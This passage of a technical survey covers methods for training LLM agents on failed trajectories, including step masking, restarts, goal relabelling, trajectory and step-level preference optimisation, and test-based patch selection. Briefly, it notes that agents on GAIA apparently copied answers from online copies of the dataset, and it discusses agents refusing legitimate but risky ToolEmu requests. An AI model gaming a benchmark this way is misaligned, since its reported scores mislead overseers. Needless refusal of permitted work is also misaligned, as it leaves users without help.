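| 5 | Makes the parser accept 29 February in every year divisible by four | Harmful | No | Yes | No |
| 6 | Reruns the script, which now passes, and submits | Good | No | Yes | Yes |

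Step rejection trains the model on the search, the reproduction and the recovery in step 4, but not on the two wrong edits. Training on the unfiltered trajectory would include those edits, and rejecting the whole trajectory would discard the useful steps as well.

It also teaches step 6, which is a weakness of the method. Submitting after a passing check is reasonable, but here the agent submits a wrong fix after testing only one date. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs with human-checked labels. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct by itself. Mistakes also tend to cluster. In software tasks, 40.4% of the steps right after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those after a correct one. A failed run can therefore teach partial recoveries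 like step 4, but it never shows the agent recovering completely.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Slinko and colleagues took 5,000 passing and 5,000 failing trajectories from the SWE-smith data and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different combinations of them. They evaluated each trained model seven times. Before training, the model solved 7.0% of the tasks, according to another team's measurement with the same scaffold.

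| Training data | Tasks solved | Pass@7 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing and failing, no critic mask | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Passing only (rejection fine-tuning) | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Passing, plus failing with mask (step rejection) | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Passing and failing, both with mask | 29.4% | 41.2% |
| Failing only, no critic mask (three models) | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failing only, with mask (two models) | 29.7% | 43.2% |

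Compared with training on all trajectories, discarding the failures added 2.4 points, while keeping them but masking their bad steps added 3.7. Step rejection therefore beat ordinary rejection fine-tuning by 1.3 points, or six or seven tasks out of 500. Both methods had the same pass@7, which suggests that the masked failures made the model more reliable without extending the range of tasks it could solve.

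Perhaps more strikingly, a model trained only on failed trajectories, mistakes included, gained about nine-tenths as much over the base model as one trained only on successful ones. A model can evidently learn much of what fine-tuning teaches at this level, such as how to use the tools and move around a repository, from failed attempts too.

The 1.3-point difference is less certain. A bootstrap analysis, which resamples the results to estimate their uncertainty, gave a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points. But two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, and the main comparison appears to use one trained model per method. The team repeated the training only on the failing trajectories. The three unmasked models scored 28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%, and the two masked ones 29.8% and 29.5%. Both masked models beat all three unmasked ones, which would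 happen one time in ten if masking had no effect.

The experiment also doesn't compare adding masked failures with adding more successes. The SWE-smith data contains roughly 9,750 passing trajectories, of which the team used 5,000, and adding the rest might have helped more than adding the failures. Step rejection is most useful when a developer has no more successes to add.

### Does the critic know which steps were wrong?

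The main objection to step rejection is that most steps have no ground truth. Tests can check the final patch, but no test shows whether opening a particular file was a mistake. The critic compares each step with a solution it generated itself, which may be wrong. Even if the solution is right, the critic may mark reasonable exploration as a mistake because its solution already locates the bug.

Slinko and colleagues compared the critic's labels with their own on 444 steps from 20 trajectories. They labeled about 24% of the steps harmful, or roughly 106. The published precision and recall imply that the critic flagged about 50 steps, including 30 of those 106, and missed the other 76. At that recall, and if its misses are independent, the critic would flag both wrong edits in the leap-day example about 8% of the time and neither about 52% of the time. The method therefore often trains the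 model to imitate most of the mistakes in a failed trajectory.

Its false alarms may also do harm. When the team masked the passing trajectories too, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. Passing trajectories contain fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the flagged steps were probably sound. Training noise could explain some of the drop, but the result is a reason to test any mask applied to successful trajectories, such as the one in Iris, before relying on it.

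Even strong recent models usually fail to find where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks. About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

Evidence also suggests that step labels are meaningful. Two annotators who independently marked the first mistake agreed well on its location, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, which avoids penalizing exploration in hindsight. Models can also learn to locate first mistakes. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,904 labelled runs, did so more accurately than the much larger models.

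Because most steps are correct, the reward for training such a verifier should not favor labeling every step correct. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. A verifier that labels every step correct has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, so the average of the two would give it 0.5, while the product $R_c R_i$ gives it 0. Scout's reward on failed runs therefore uses the product, plus a smaller term for recognizing that the run failed.

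A mask can also help even if it is inaccurate. About 60% of the steps that the JetBrains critic flagged were harmful, compared with 24% of all steps, so the mask removes mistakes at a much higher rate than sound steps. It is unclear whether a critic like Scout would increase the 1.3-point gain, because Rahman and colleagues used Scout to choose among finished runs rather than to mask training data.

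### Restarting from an expert's failed attempt

If a developer can restore the environment to an earlier state, the agent can test part of a failed trajectory by continuing from that state. Lan, Bai and colleagues did this in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025), using WebShop, a simulated online store. GPT-4, their expert, succeeded on only about 35% of the training tasks. But its failed attempts often included actions the smaller agent hadn't learned, such as clicking "Next" when nothing on the first page of results fit the request.

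In the experiments, the agent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, continued each expert trajectory from five evenly spaced checkpoints. If the agent succeeds from a checkpoint, the expert's actions before it and the agent's actions after it form a complete trajectory that passes the check. The method can then train on the expert's actions without using a critic to score them. When several checkpoints lead to success, it picks the trajectory with the fewest expert actions.

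The restarts also show where the expert may have gone wrong. If the agent succeeds from one checkpoint but fails from the next, the method treats the actions between them as harmful. It then looks for a successful trajectory that passes through the bad state, masks everything before that state and trains on the recovery. Step rejection uses the same mask, but here the recovery leads to a verified success.

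| Training method | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All expert trajectories | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Successful expert trajectories only | 46.4% | 61.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, six attempts per task | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Restarts from expert trajectories | 58.4% | 68.5% |

ScienceWorld simulates science experiments in text, and its tasks are longer. The last two methods use the same number of attempts per task in each round, so the gain of about five or six points doesn't come from extra sampling. Adding trajectories from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the WebShop score to 62.0%, although this required more restarts.

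Each checkpoint gets only one restart per round, so luck affects the labels. If the agent has a 50% chance of success from each of two neighboring checkpoints, it will succeed from the first and fail from the second a quarter of the time, even if the actions between them were harmless. A success also doesn't show that every earlier expert action helped, since the agent may have succeeded despite some of them. The larger limitation is that the method has to restore intermediate states, which is easy in a simulated store but usually impossible on a live website.

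### Keeping the correct early stages

Some agents work through fixed stages, and a developer can check each stage against the known fix. *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this check development-contextualized rejection sampling. The teacher model, DeepSeek R1, chose the files to change, then located the fault, wrote a patch and wrote code to reproduce the bug.

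The team checked the chosen files and edit locations against the developers' patch. They ran the reproduction code on the original program, where it had to report the bug, and again with the developers' patch applied, where it had to report the bug fixed. If the teacher's patch was wrong but the earlier stages were right, they discarded the patch and trained on those stages. For the leap-day attempt, they would keep the choice of file and the reproduction script.

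The developers' patch gives this filter ground truth that the JetBrains critic lacks, but only for a few stages. The filter may reject a valid fix made in a different place from the developers'. It also can't tell useful searches from wasted ones within a stage.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data solved 37.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.0% without the filter. This gain comes from the whole procedure, which also removes issues the untrained model can already solve in one attempt. Accuracy at finding the right file rose only from 71.4% to 72.2%, so most of the gain seems to have come from better patches. The experiment doesn't show whether keeping the early stages of failed attempts helped.

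### Changing the goal to match the result

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) keeps the failed trajectory intact and changes the task. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement-learning method. A robot arm that misses its target still reaches some position, so the attempt can serve as a successful example of reaching that position.

AgentHER first discards trajectories with serious flaws, such as invented observations, and summarizes what the agent achieved in the rest. GPT-4o mini then writes a new request that the trajectory would satisfy, and Qwen2.5-72B checks whether it does. Processing 3,000 failures from WebArena cost about $3 and produced 2,144 new examples.

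A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 500 successes solved 17.8% of 200 held-out WebArena tasks. With AgentHER's examples added, it solved 26.5%. Training on the 3,000 failures with their original goals gave only 13.9%, so the new goals matter, not just the extra data. Part of the gain came from DPO; without it, the model solved 24.0%. AgentHER's preference pairs use the same trajectory on both sides and change only the request, whereas the derivation of DPO relies on both sides sharing a prompt.

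Ding reports that human annotators judged 97.1% of 137 sampled WebArena examples valid, and 96.0% of 132 from ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks. With a sample of 137, the true WebArena rate could plausibly be from 93% to 99%. No whole number of valid examples out of 132 gives the reported ToolBench figure, since 126 would be 95.5% and 127 would be 96.2%.

One of AgentHER's published examples also raises doubts. A user asked for open GitLab issues that nobody had updated in 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, kept the eight with recent updates, and answered that there were eight open issues and none were stale. AgentHER changed the request to "List all open issues assigned to me", with labels and dates, and both models accepted it. But the agent's answer gives the wrong number of issues and doesn't list them, so it also fails the new request.

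The second check also doesn't cover every accepted request. If the first model's confidence in a new request is slightly below the threshold, the published algorithm can still accept the request as a fallback without sending it to the second model. With a threshold of 0.5, this applies to confidence scores from 0.4 up to 0.5.

Relabelling suits information-gathering tasks, where facts found for one question can answer another. It is harder to apply to repairs. The failed leap-day patch would satisfy a request to accept 29 February in every year divisible by four, but using that example would train the model to write incorrect date checks.

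### Judges that don't see the result

A developer can also judge a failed trajectory as a whole, by how the agent worked. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026), Zou, Ma and colleagues built 1,535 long command-line tasks and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt each one twice. A GPT-5.6 model then read every trajectory without seeing the reward or a pass-or-fail label.

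The judge requires that the record be coherent and free of leaked answers or forbidden shortcuts, that the agent use evidence from the environment to guide its actions, and that the steps build on each other. An attempt that ends at an unsolved obstacle can qualify if the agent diagnosed problems and revised its approach. Withholding the result should make the judge less likely to rate a method by whether it worked, though the judge may still infer the result from test output in the trajectory.

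The filter kept 2,852 of 3,070 trajectories, or 93%. The teacher's pass rate was 50% on a sample of 100 tasks. If that rate holds for the full set, failures make up at least 46% of the training data, even if every rejected trajectory was a failure. The filter accepts or rejects whole trajectories, so the mistakes in those failures stay in the data.

Fine-tuning on this set raised Qwen3.5-27B from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so a training set with many failures can produce a large gain. The main analyses vary the teacher, the model size and the amount of data, but not the filter, so it is unclear whether the failures helped or whether the model would have done better with only the successes.

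## Critical Step Optimization: preference pairs from trajectories that diverge

Unlike a loss mask, a preference update can make bad steps less likely. When each pair consists of two whole trajectories, as in OffSeeker's preference stage, the worse trajectory also contains sensible actions, and the update can make those less likely too. Later methods therefore build pairs at the point where a good attempt and a bad one diverge.

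### Whole-trajectory pairs

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO) in *Trial and Error*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert trajectories and had it attempt each training task once. Whenever the model's attempt and the expert trajectory earned different rewards, they paired the two and marked the higher-scoring one as better. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO and used the updated model to produce new attempts for another round.

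For a trajectory $\tau$ with actions $a_t$ and histories $h_t$, the log-ratio in the DPO loss becomes a sum over steps:

$$\rho_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\rho_\theta(\tau_w) - \rho_\theta(\tau_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Each action's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. As in the policy gradient, the environment's probabilities drop out, here because they are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio.

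The table shows average rewards out of 100 on WebShop (shopping), ScienceWorld (science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks in text). "New" tasks are of a different type from the training tasks.

| Training method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
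| Rejection fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO's advantage over rejection fine-tuning was largest on the new ScienceWorld tasks. But on WebShop and ScienceWorld, scores rose for only two rounds before falling, and on ALFWorld the second round left the model worse than it was before any preference training. Song and colleagues attribute these declines to overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

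The method also needs a reasonably competent starting agent. Training the untuned model only on pairs built from its own attempts, without expert trajectories, lowered its WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection fine-tuning raised the score to 48.4, and adding preference pairs after that raised it to 51.2.

### Why the loss works in predictable environments

Song and colleagues derived their loss by treating the whole trajectory as a single answer. *SDPO* (2025), which trains social agents on segments of conversations, argues that they extended DPO this way without a rigorous proof. A short derivation shows when the extension is valid.

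Suppose the goal is to maximize total reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the reference at each step. Let $V(h)$ be the best achievable value of this objective from history $h$, with $V = 0$ once the attempt ends, and let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} = r_t + \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t\big] - V(h_t).$$

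If the environment is deterministic, the expected next value is simply the actual next value. When we add the equation over all steps, every $V$ except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the total reward $R(\tau)$ and the value of the starting point remain:

$$\beta\,\rho^*(\tau) = R(\tau) - V(h_1).$$

Both trajectories in a pair start from the same task, so $V(h_1)$ cancels in the difference. The optimal policy's log-ratios then differ by exactly the difference in reward divided by $\beta$, as the standard preference model requires.

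With random transitions, an extra term remains:

$$\beta\,\rho^*(\tau) = R(\tau) - V(h_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t\big] - V(h_{t+1})\Big).$$

This term corrects for luck. Suppose two agents send the same query, and the search engine returns the decisive page half the time. One agent gets the page, succeeds and receives a reward of 1, while the other doesn't get it and receives 0. If we ignore the small divergence penalty, the value after the query is 1 with the page and 0 without it, so its expected value is 0.5. The correction is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the winner and 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 for the loser. This cancels the whole difference in reward, as it should, because neither agent chose better than the other. The loss leaves out this correction, so it credits the winner's actions for a difference that came from luck.

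The corrections average to zero over all attempts, but ranking by outcome tends to put lucky attempts on the preferred side of a pair and unlucky ones on the rejected side. The loss therefore suits a frozen code repository better than the live web.

### Length and early steps in DMPO

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that ordinary DPO doesn't suit multi-turn tasks, because the term that normalizes the optimal policy depends on the current state and doesn't cancel. In the derivation above, these terms are the values $V(h_t)$, which cancel when the environment is deterministic, so the objection applies mainly when the environment's responses vary.

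Their alternative, DMPO, limits how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action, compared with the reference, rather than how it acts in each state. An agent can reach a late step only through its earlier actions, so those earlier actions count again in every later term. After adjusting for length, each step's log-ratio has the weight

$$\phi(t, T) = \gamma^{t}\,\frac{1 - \gamma^{T-t}}{1 - \gamma^{T}},$$

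where $t$ counts from 0, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps, the first step has a weight of 1, the sixth about 0.37 and the last about 0.06. The weights of a 40-step trajectory add up to about twice those of a ten-step one, whereas in the unweighted loss they would add up to four times as much.

DMPO helps when long failed trajectories are mostly noise. Shi and colleagues tested pairs whose rejected trajectory contained repeated actions or meaningless text, and DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons. As the rejected trajectories grew longer, DPO's results worsened quickly while DMPO's stayed fairly stable. With cleaner pairs, DMPO scored 72.4 on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 68.5 for their own run of ETO. But Song and colleagues had reported 73.8 for ETO, so DMPO's advantage may come from the rerun's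 lower score.

DMPO's theory is also disputed. *SDPO* argues that DMPO applies the preference model incorrectly and doesn't justify its length adjustment. Shi and colleagues call their loss an approximation. They treat each turn as one action and leave the token-level version of DPO, which Rafailov and others proposed in *From r to Q\** (2024), for later work. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) still uses DMPO on pairs of command-line trajectories with different test scores to check whether its generated tests provide a useful training signal.

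### A pair that splits at the fifth step

Suppose two agents work on the leap-day bug. Both list the files, open the parser, reproduce the error and read the calendar function. At the fifth step, one writes a correct edit, while the other makes the parser accept 29 February in every year divisible by four. Both then rerun the script and submit. The table shows how a preference update directly changes the probability of the losing agent's actions.

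| Losing agent's step | Whole trajectories, first four steps worded differently | Whole trajectories, first four steps identical | Pair of single actions at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4: sound preparation | Lowered | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 5: wrong edit | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered |
| 6: reruns the script and submits | Lowered | Lowered | Unchanged |

If the first four actions and responses are identical in both trajectories, their log-ratios are equal and cancel in the difference. But if the agents took the same steps and worded them differently, the log-ratios don't cancel, and the update makes the losing trajectory's good preparation less likely along with its bad edit. It also makes the winning trajectory's wording more likely, though neither wording was better.

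Separately sampled attempts usually diverge early. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 79.3% of pairs from such attempts diverged within the first fifth of the trajectory. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed agent as wrong from the start, even if its first mistake came much later.

Pairs of single actions avoid this problem but need reliable labels. Song and colleagues tried them by following the expert's trajectory up to some step, letting the agent choose the next action, and judging that action by the final reward. With the same training settings as before, the WebShop score fell from 63.1 to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a stronger penalty on moving away from the reference model brought it back only to 62.8. They suspect the final reward was too inaccurate a measure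 of a single action.

### Testing alternatives to the end

Critical Step Optimization (CSO), which Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, looks for steps where a different action would have turned a failure into a success. It has five stages:

1. The policy attempts the training tasks, and only its failed trajectories are of interest.
2. At each step of a failed trajectory, an expert model proposes five other actions.
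3. A judge scores the policy's action and the five proposals from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the policy's action scores below 0.45 and at least one proposal scores above 0.65.
4. The policy resumes the task from each high-scoring proposal and continues to the end.
5. If the final answer is correct, the proposal and the policy's original action form a preference pair.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as both expert and judge. The expert proposes only one action, and the weaker policy completes the task from there. This excludes alternatives from which only the expert could have completed the task. In the leap-day example, the expert might propose an edit that handles century years correctly. If the policy then submits it and the hidden tests pass, CSO forms a preference pair from that edit and the incorrect one.

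The training loss is ordinary DPO, with the history $h_t$ as the prompt and the two actions as the answers. Both actions start from the same history, so $V(h_t)$ cancels even in a random environment, leaving the difference in expected outcome between the two actions.

However, luck affects CSO's labels, as it affects Lan and colleagues' restarts. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time whichever action it takes at a step, at least one of five continuations succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$, and CSO records the step as critical. The judge's scores make this less likely, because a harmless action should rarely score below 0.45. Rerunning the original action several times would be a better check, but CSO doesn't do this.

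### Gains, ablations and cost

Li and colleagues started from CK-Pro-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B already fine-tuned for web research and other tool use. They tested it on 103 text-only questions from GAIA and 100 from XBench-DeepSearch, averaging three runs.

| Model or training method | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| CK-Pro-8B | 35.9% | 23% |
| + rejection fine-tuning | 34.9% | 20% |
| + ETO | 38.9% | 22% |
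| + Step-DPO (judge's scores at every step) | 38.9% | 25% |
| + IPR (step pairs from trajectory outcomes) | 44.6% | 24% |
| + CSO | 49.5% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 27% |

CSO answers about 14 more GAIA questions than the starting model and about five more than IPR. On the hardest GAIA level, the gain from 8.3% to 16.7% appears to be a single question. Over repeated rounds, ETO's score on the easiest level rose at first but fell below the starting model's by the third round, while CSO's reached 61.5% in the second and stayed there. This fits the blame problem, because each round of ETO lowers the probability of additional sensible actions.

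An ablation shows that running the alternatives to the end is the important part:

| How CSO selects pairs | Pairs | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, then continuation to the end | 671 | 49.5% |
| Continuation only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Judge only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

Without the judge, the agent answers about one fewer question correctly, so the judge mainly reduces the amount of data and the number of continuations. Without the continuations, the agent answers about six fewer correctly. If the counts come from the same failed trajectories, only 16% of the pairs that the judge approved (671 of 4,126) led to a correct answer. Some of the other alternatives may have been good actions that the policy failed to build on, but the judge's approval was clearly a poor sign that the agent would succeed. Li and colleagues say that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of trajectory steps. That figure matches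 the same ratio, so it is probably a share of the judge's candidates rather than of all steps.

Pairing the expert's successful actions with the policy's failed ones gave a score of 49.5%, compared with 46.6% when both actions came from the expert and 42.7% when both came from the policy. Three proposals per step gave 46.6%, and seven were no better than five. Weaker experts produced smaller but still clear gains. On the easiest GAIA level, the score rose from 46.2% to 56.4% with the open model Qwen3-235B and to 53.8% with GPT-4.1.

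Li and colleagues also tried judge thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60, which gave 48.5%. They call these thresholds stricter and report fewer candidates, but by their own definition the thresholds are looser and should produce at least as many candidates from the same trajectories.

All the preference methods begin by sampling trajectories from the policy. Li and colleagues estimate that one round uses a further 141 million tokens for Step-DPO, 168 million for CSO and 212 million for ETO. The estimate for CSO lists the judge's scoring and the continuations, but not the expert's five proposals at every step, so the true total is probably higher. If one round produced all 671 pairs, each pair took about 250,000 extra tokens.

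CSO also requires a task with a known answer and an environment that the agent can resume partway through the task. The judge's prompt penalizes copying answers from online copies of the GAIA dataset, which suggests that agents had sometimes found those copies. A benchmark score would include any answers obtained that way.

### Preferences from expert trajectories alone

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds preference pairs from expert trajectories without generating continuations or running anything in the environment. At each of the expert's steps, the student model samples four actions, and a program discards those that it can't parse or that match the expert's. The expert's action becomes the better side of a pair, and the most probable remaining action becomes the worse side.

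The method assumes that any action different from the expert's is worse. When the airline passenger wants a new flight and an extra bag, the expert might change the flight first and the student might add the bag first. Both orders are equally right, but the method treats the student's action as a negative example. CSO would avoid many such errors because it requires the original attempt to fail and the alternative to succeed.

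Chen and Yuille add two safeguards. They keep the ordinary fine-tuning loss on expert actions during preference training, because DPO alone can make both the preferred and the rejected action less likely. They also present the same decision in several formats, for instance by renaming tools, so that the model learns which action to take rather than how the expert writes it. Removing the fine-tuning loss from the preference stage lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's score on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, from 90.9% to 72.5%. The model scored zero without any fine-tuning before the preference stage, because none of its output could be parsed.

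These results are for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model over three random seeds. Mind2Web tests single steps on websites, and GRPO can't use its recorded trajectories.

| Training method | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning with varied formats | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| ETO | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| GRPO | 40.0% | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4% | 64.4% |

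On τ-bench, the preference pairs account for most of the improvement, since varied formats alone added only 2.1 points. Agentic-DPO's lead over GRPO is well within the noise, but its training steps took only 1.6 times as long as those of ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. ETO's results on τ-bench had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, which suggests that whole-trajectory pairs made training unstable.

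The pairs cover only situations that the expert encountered. A student that makes a mistake soon reaches states outside those trajectories that it wasn't directly trained on. CSO starts from the policy's own failures and can include such states, so it may teach recovery better. The two methods haven't been compared on the same benchmark.

### Keeping several ways to succeed

Training on pairs of successes and failures can leave an agent with a single way to do a task, because these pairs don't determine how the model should divide probability between two actions that both lead to success. This is a problem when a website changes and the usual route no longer works. It also limits candidate selection, because a verifier has little to choose from when the attempts are nearly identical.

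Ko and colleagues address this with Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO). They take a successful trajectory, restore the environment at several points along it, and have an expert model try different actions from each. The expert then completes each branch, which succeeds or fails. Unlike in CSO, the student doesn't have to complete the branch itself, so some successful branches may be too difficult for it.

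For a success and a failure from the same state, DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss. For two successes, it trains the model toward a target ratio between their probabilities. If $q_{\text{ref}}(j)$ is the reference model's probability for successful branch $j$, rescaled so that the successful branches add up to 1, the target is

$$q(j) = \frac{q_{\text{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k} q_{\text{ref}}(k)^{\alpha}}.$$

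With $\alpha = 1$, the successful branches keep their original ratio, and with $\alpha = 0$ they all become equally likely. Ko and colleagues use 0.5. At that value, if the reference gives two successful branches 80% and 20%, the targets are about 67% and 33%, which lowers the ratio from 4:1 to 2:1.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop and two simpler puzzle and navigation environments. Coverage in the table is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts, averaged over tasks. DPO and DDO used the same branches.

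| Model | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned reference | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO slightly raised success but narrowed the range of strategies, whereas DDO improved both. Sampling more randomly from the DPO model raised its coverage to 0.39, but its success rate stayed at 67%. In another test, Ko and colleagues changed one action in a successful trajectory and let the model continue. The DDO model recovered 75.2% of the time and the DPO model 69.7%. The experiments used small environments that a program can restore exactly, so it is unclear how well DDO would work on real websites or with larger agents.

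DPO also did better with pairs from the branches than with pairs from separate attempts. Its success rate rose from 76% to 84% in the navigation environment and from 78% to 94% in the puzzle environment.

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) pursues the same aim for repository patches. Its method, EntroPO, adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. In general, if such a reward has strength $\lambda$ and $Q(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, the optimal policy has the form

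$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(h,a)}{\beta+\lambda}\right).$$

When $\lambda = \beta$, the exponent on the reference is 0.5, the same flattening that Ko and colleagues apply. But an entropy reward flattens the probabilities of all actions, including bad ones, while DDO flattens only those of known successes.

EntroPO's gains were larger with candidate selection, which would be expected if it produces more varied patches. Using both raised one small model's resolve rate above 10%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B gained more than GLM-4.5-Air. With selection, EntroPO also outperformed DeepSWE, a system trained with online reinforcement learning. The paper presents this as evidence that offline preference training can be more effective, but comparing complete systems can't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of the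 base model and the verifier.

### The ranking criterion decides what the agent learns

Better-aligned pairs don't help if the ranking uses the wrong criterion. Plaut (2026) tested this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* by ranking the same trajectories by safety, helpfulness or the average of the two. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 requests in which a language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but carry risks. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without specifying the new dose.

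Plaut collected 3,888 trajectories by running 27 models on every task. Two judges, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The judges had a list of each task's risks that the agent didn't have. Two trajectories formed a pair only if their scores differed by at least 2. These are typical scores:

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
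| Refuses the request | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task at once, unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Offers clear options without acting | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

A safety ranking places refusal above unsafe completion, and a helpfulness ranking does the opposite. Refusing and acting safely both score 3 for safety, so the safety ranking produces no preference pair between them and doesn't train the model to choose the more useful one.

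Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on half of the tasks and tested them on the rest. Some models had one stage of training, and others had a safety stage followed by a helpfulness stage, or the reverse. The judge that scored a trained model was never the one whose rankings had trained it. To measure how much safety training survived, he compared three models:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S, H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}.$$

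$S$ stands for training on safety alone, $H$ for training on helpfulness alone, and $S, H$ for training on safety and then helpfulness. If the safety scores were 2.5 for $S$, 1.5 for $H$ and 2.3 for $S, H$, persistence would be 0.8.

On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training, depending on the strength of the DPO penalty. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo the safety gains, as earlier work on chat models had found. He can't rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, and the result comes from one benchmark and one training method.

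Across all the training runs, models that became safer also became less helpful ($R^2 = 0.77$). Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated in the training data, and models such as GPT-5.1 scored well on both, so the data didn't force this trade-off. Ranking by the average of the two scores only moved the trained models to another point on the same trade-off line.

Plaut notes that the combined ranking yielded far fewer pairs, and the minimum gap may have removed the most useful ones. At the typical scores above, acting safely averages 3, refusal averages 1.5, and unsafe completion averages 1.5 to 2. Both gaps are below the minimum of 2, so the combined data would usually contain no pairs in which acting safely is preferred to refusal or unsafe completion.

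## R2E-Gym: choosing among patches with tests and a trained verifier

Without hidden tests, developers can choose among patches for a new bug by having a model write tests for the issue or by training a verifier to read each attempt, as Pan and colleagues did in SWE-Gym. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on the same patches and then combined them.

R2E-Gym's agent is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned on 3,321 successful trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training tasks came from ordinary code changes, most of which had no bug report, so a language model wrote the reports and some of the tests. Synthetic reports worked almost as well as real ones. With 400 training trajectories of each kind, the agent scored 28.0% using real reports and 27.8% using synthetic ones.

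For the selection experiment, the agent made 26 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| How the patch is chosen | Tasks solved | Recovered headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Trained verifier | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Tests and trained verifier | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect choice (pass@26) | 64.4% | 100% |

Jain and colleagues also worked out why each verifier stopped improving at around 43%, and the two turned out to fail for different reasons.

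### Writing and counting the tests

A second fine-tuned copy of the 32-billion-parameter model writes the tests. This testing agent explores the repository, reads the existing tests, and writes a script with ten new tests that cover different inputs and edge cases. Each test prints whether the issue is resolved, still present, or impossible to check because of another error. Jain and colleagues sampled the testing agent seven times per task.

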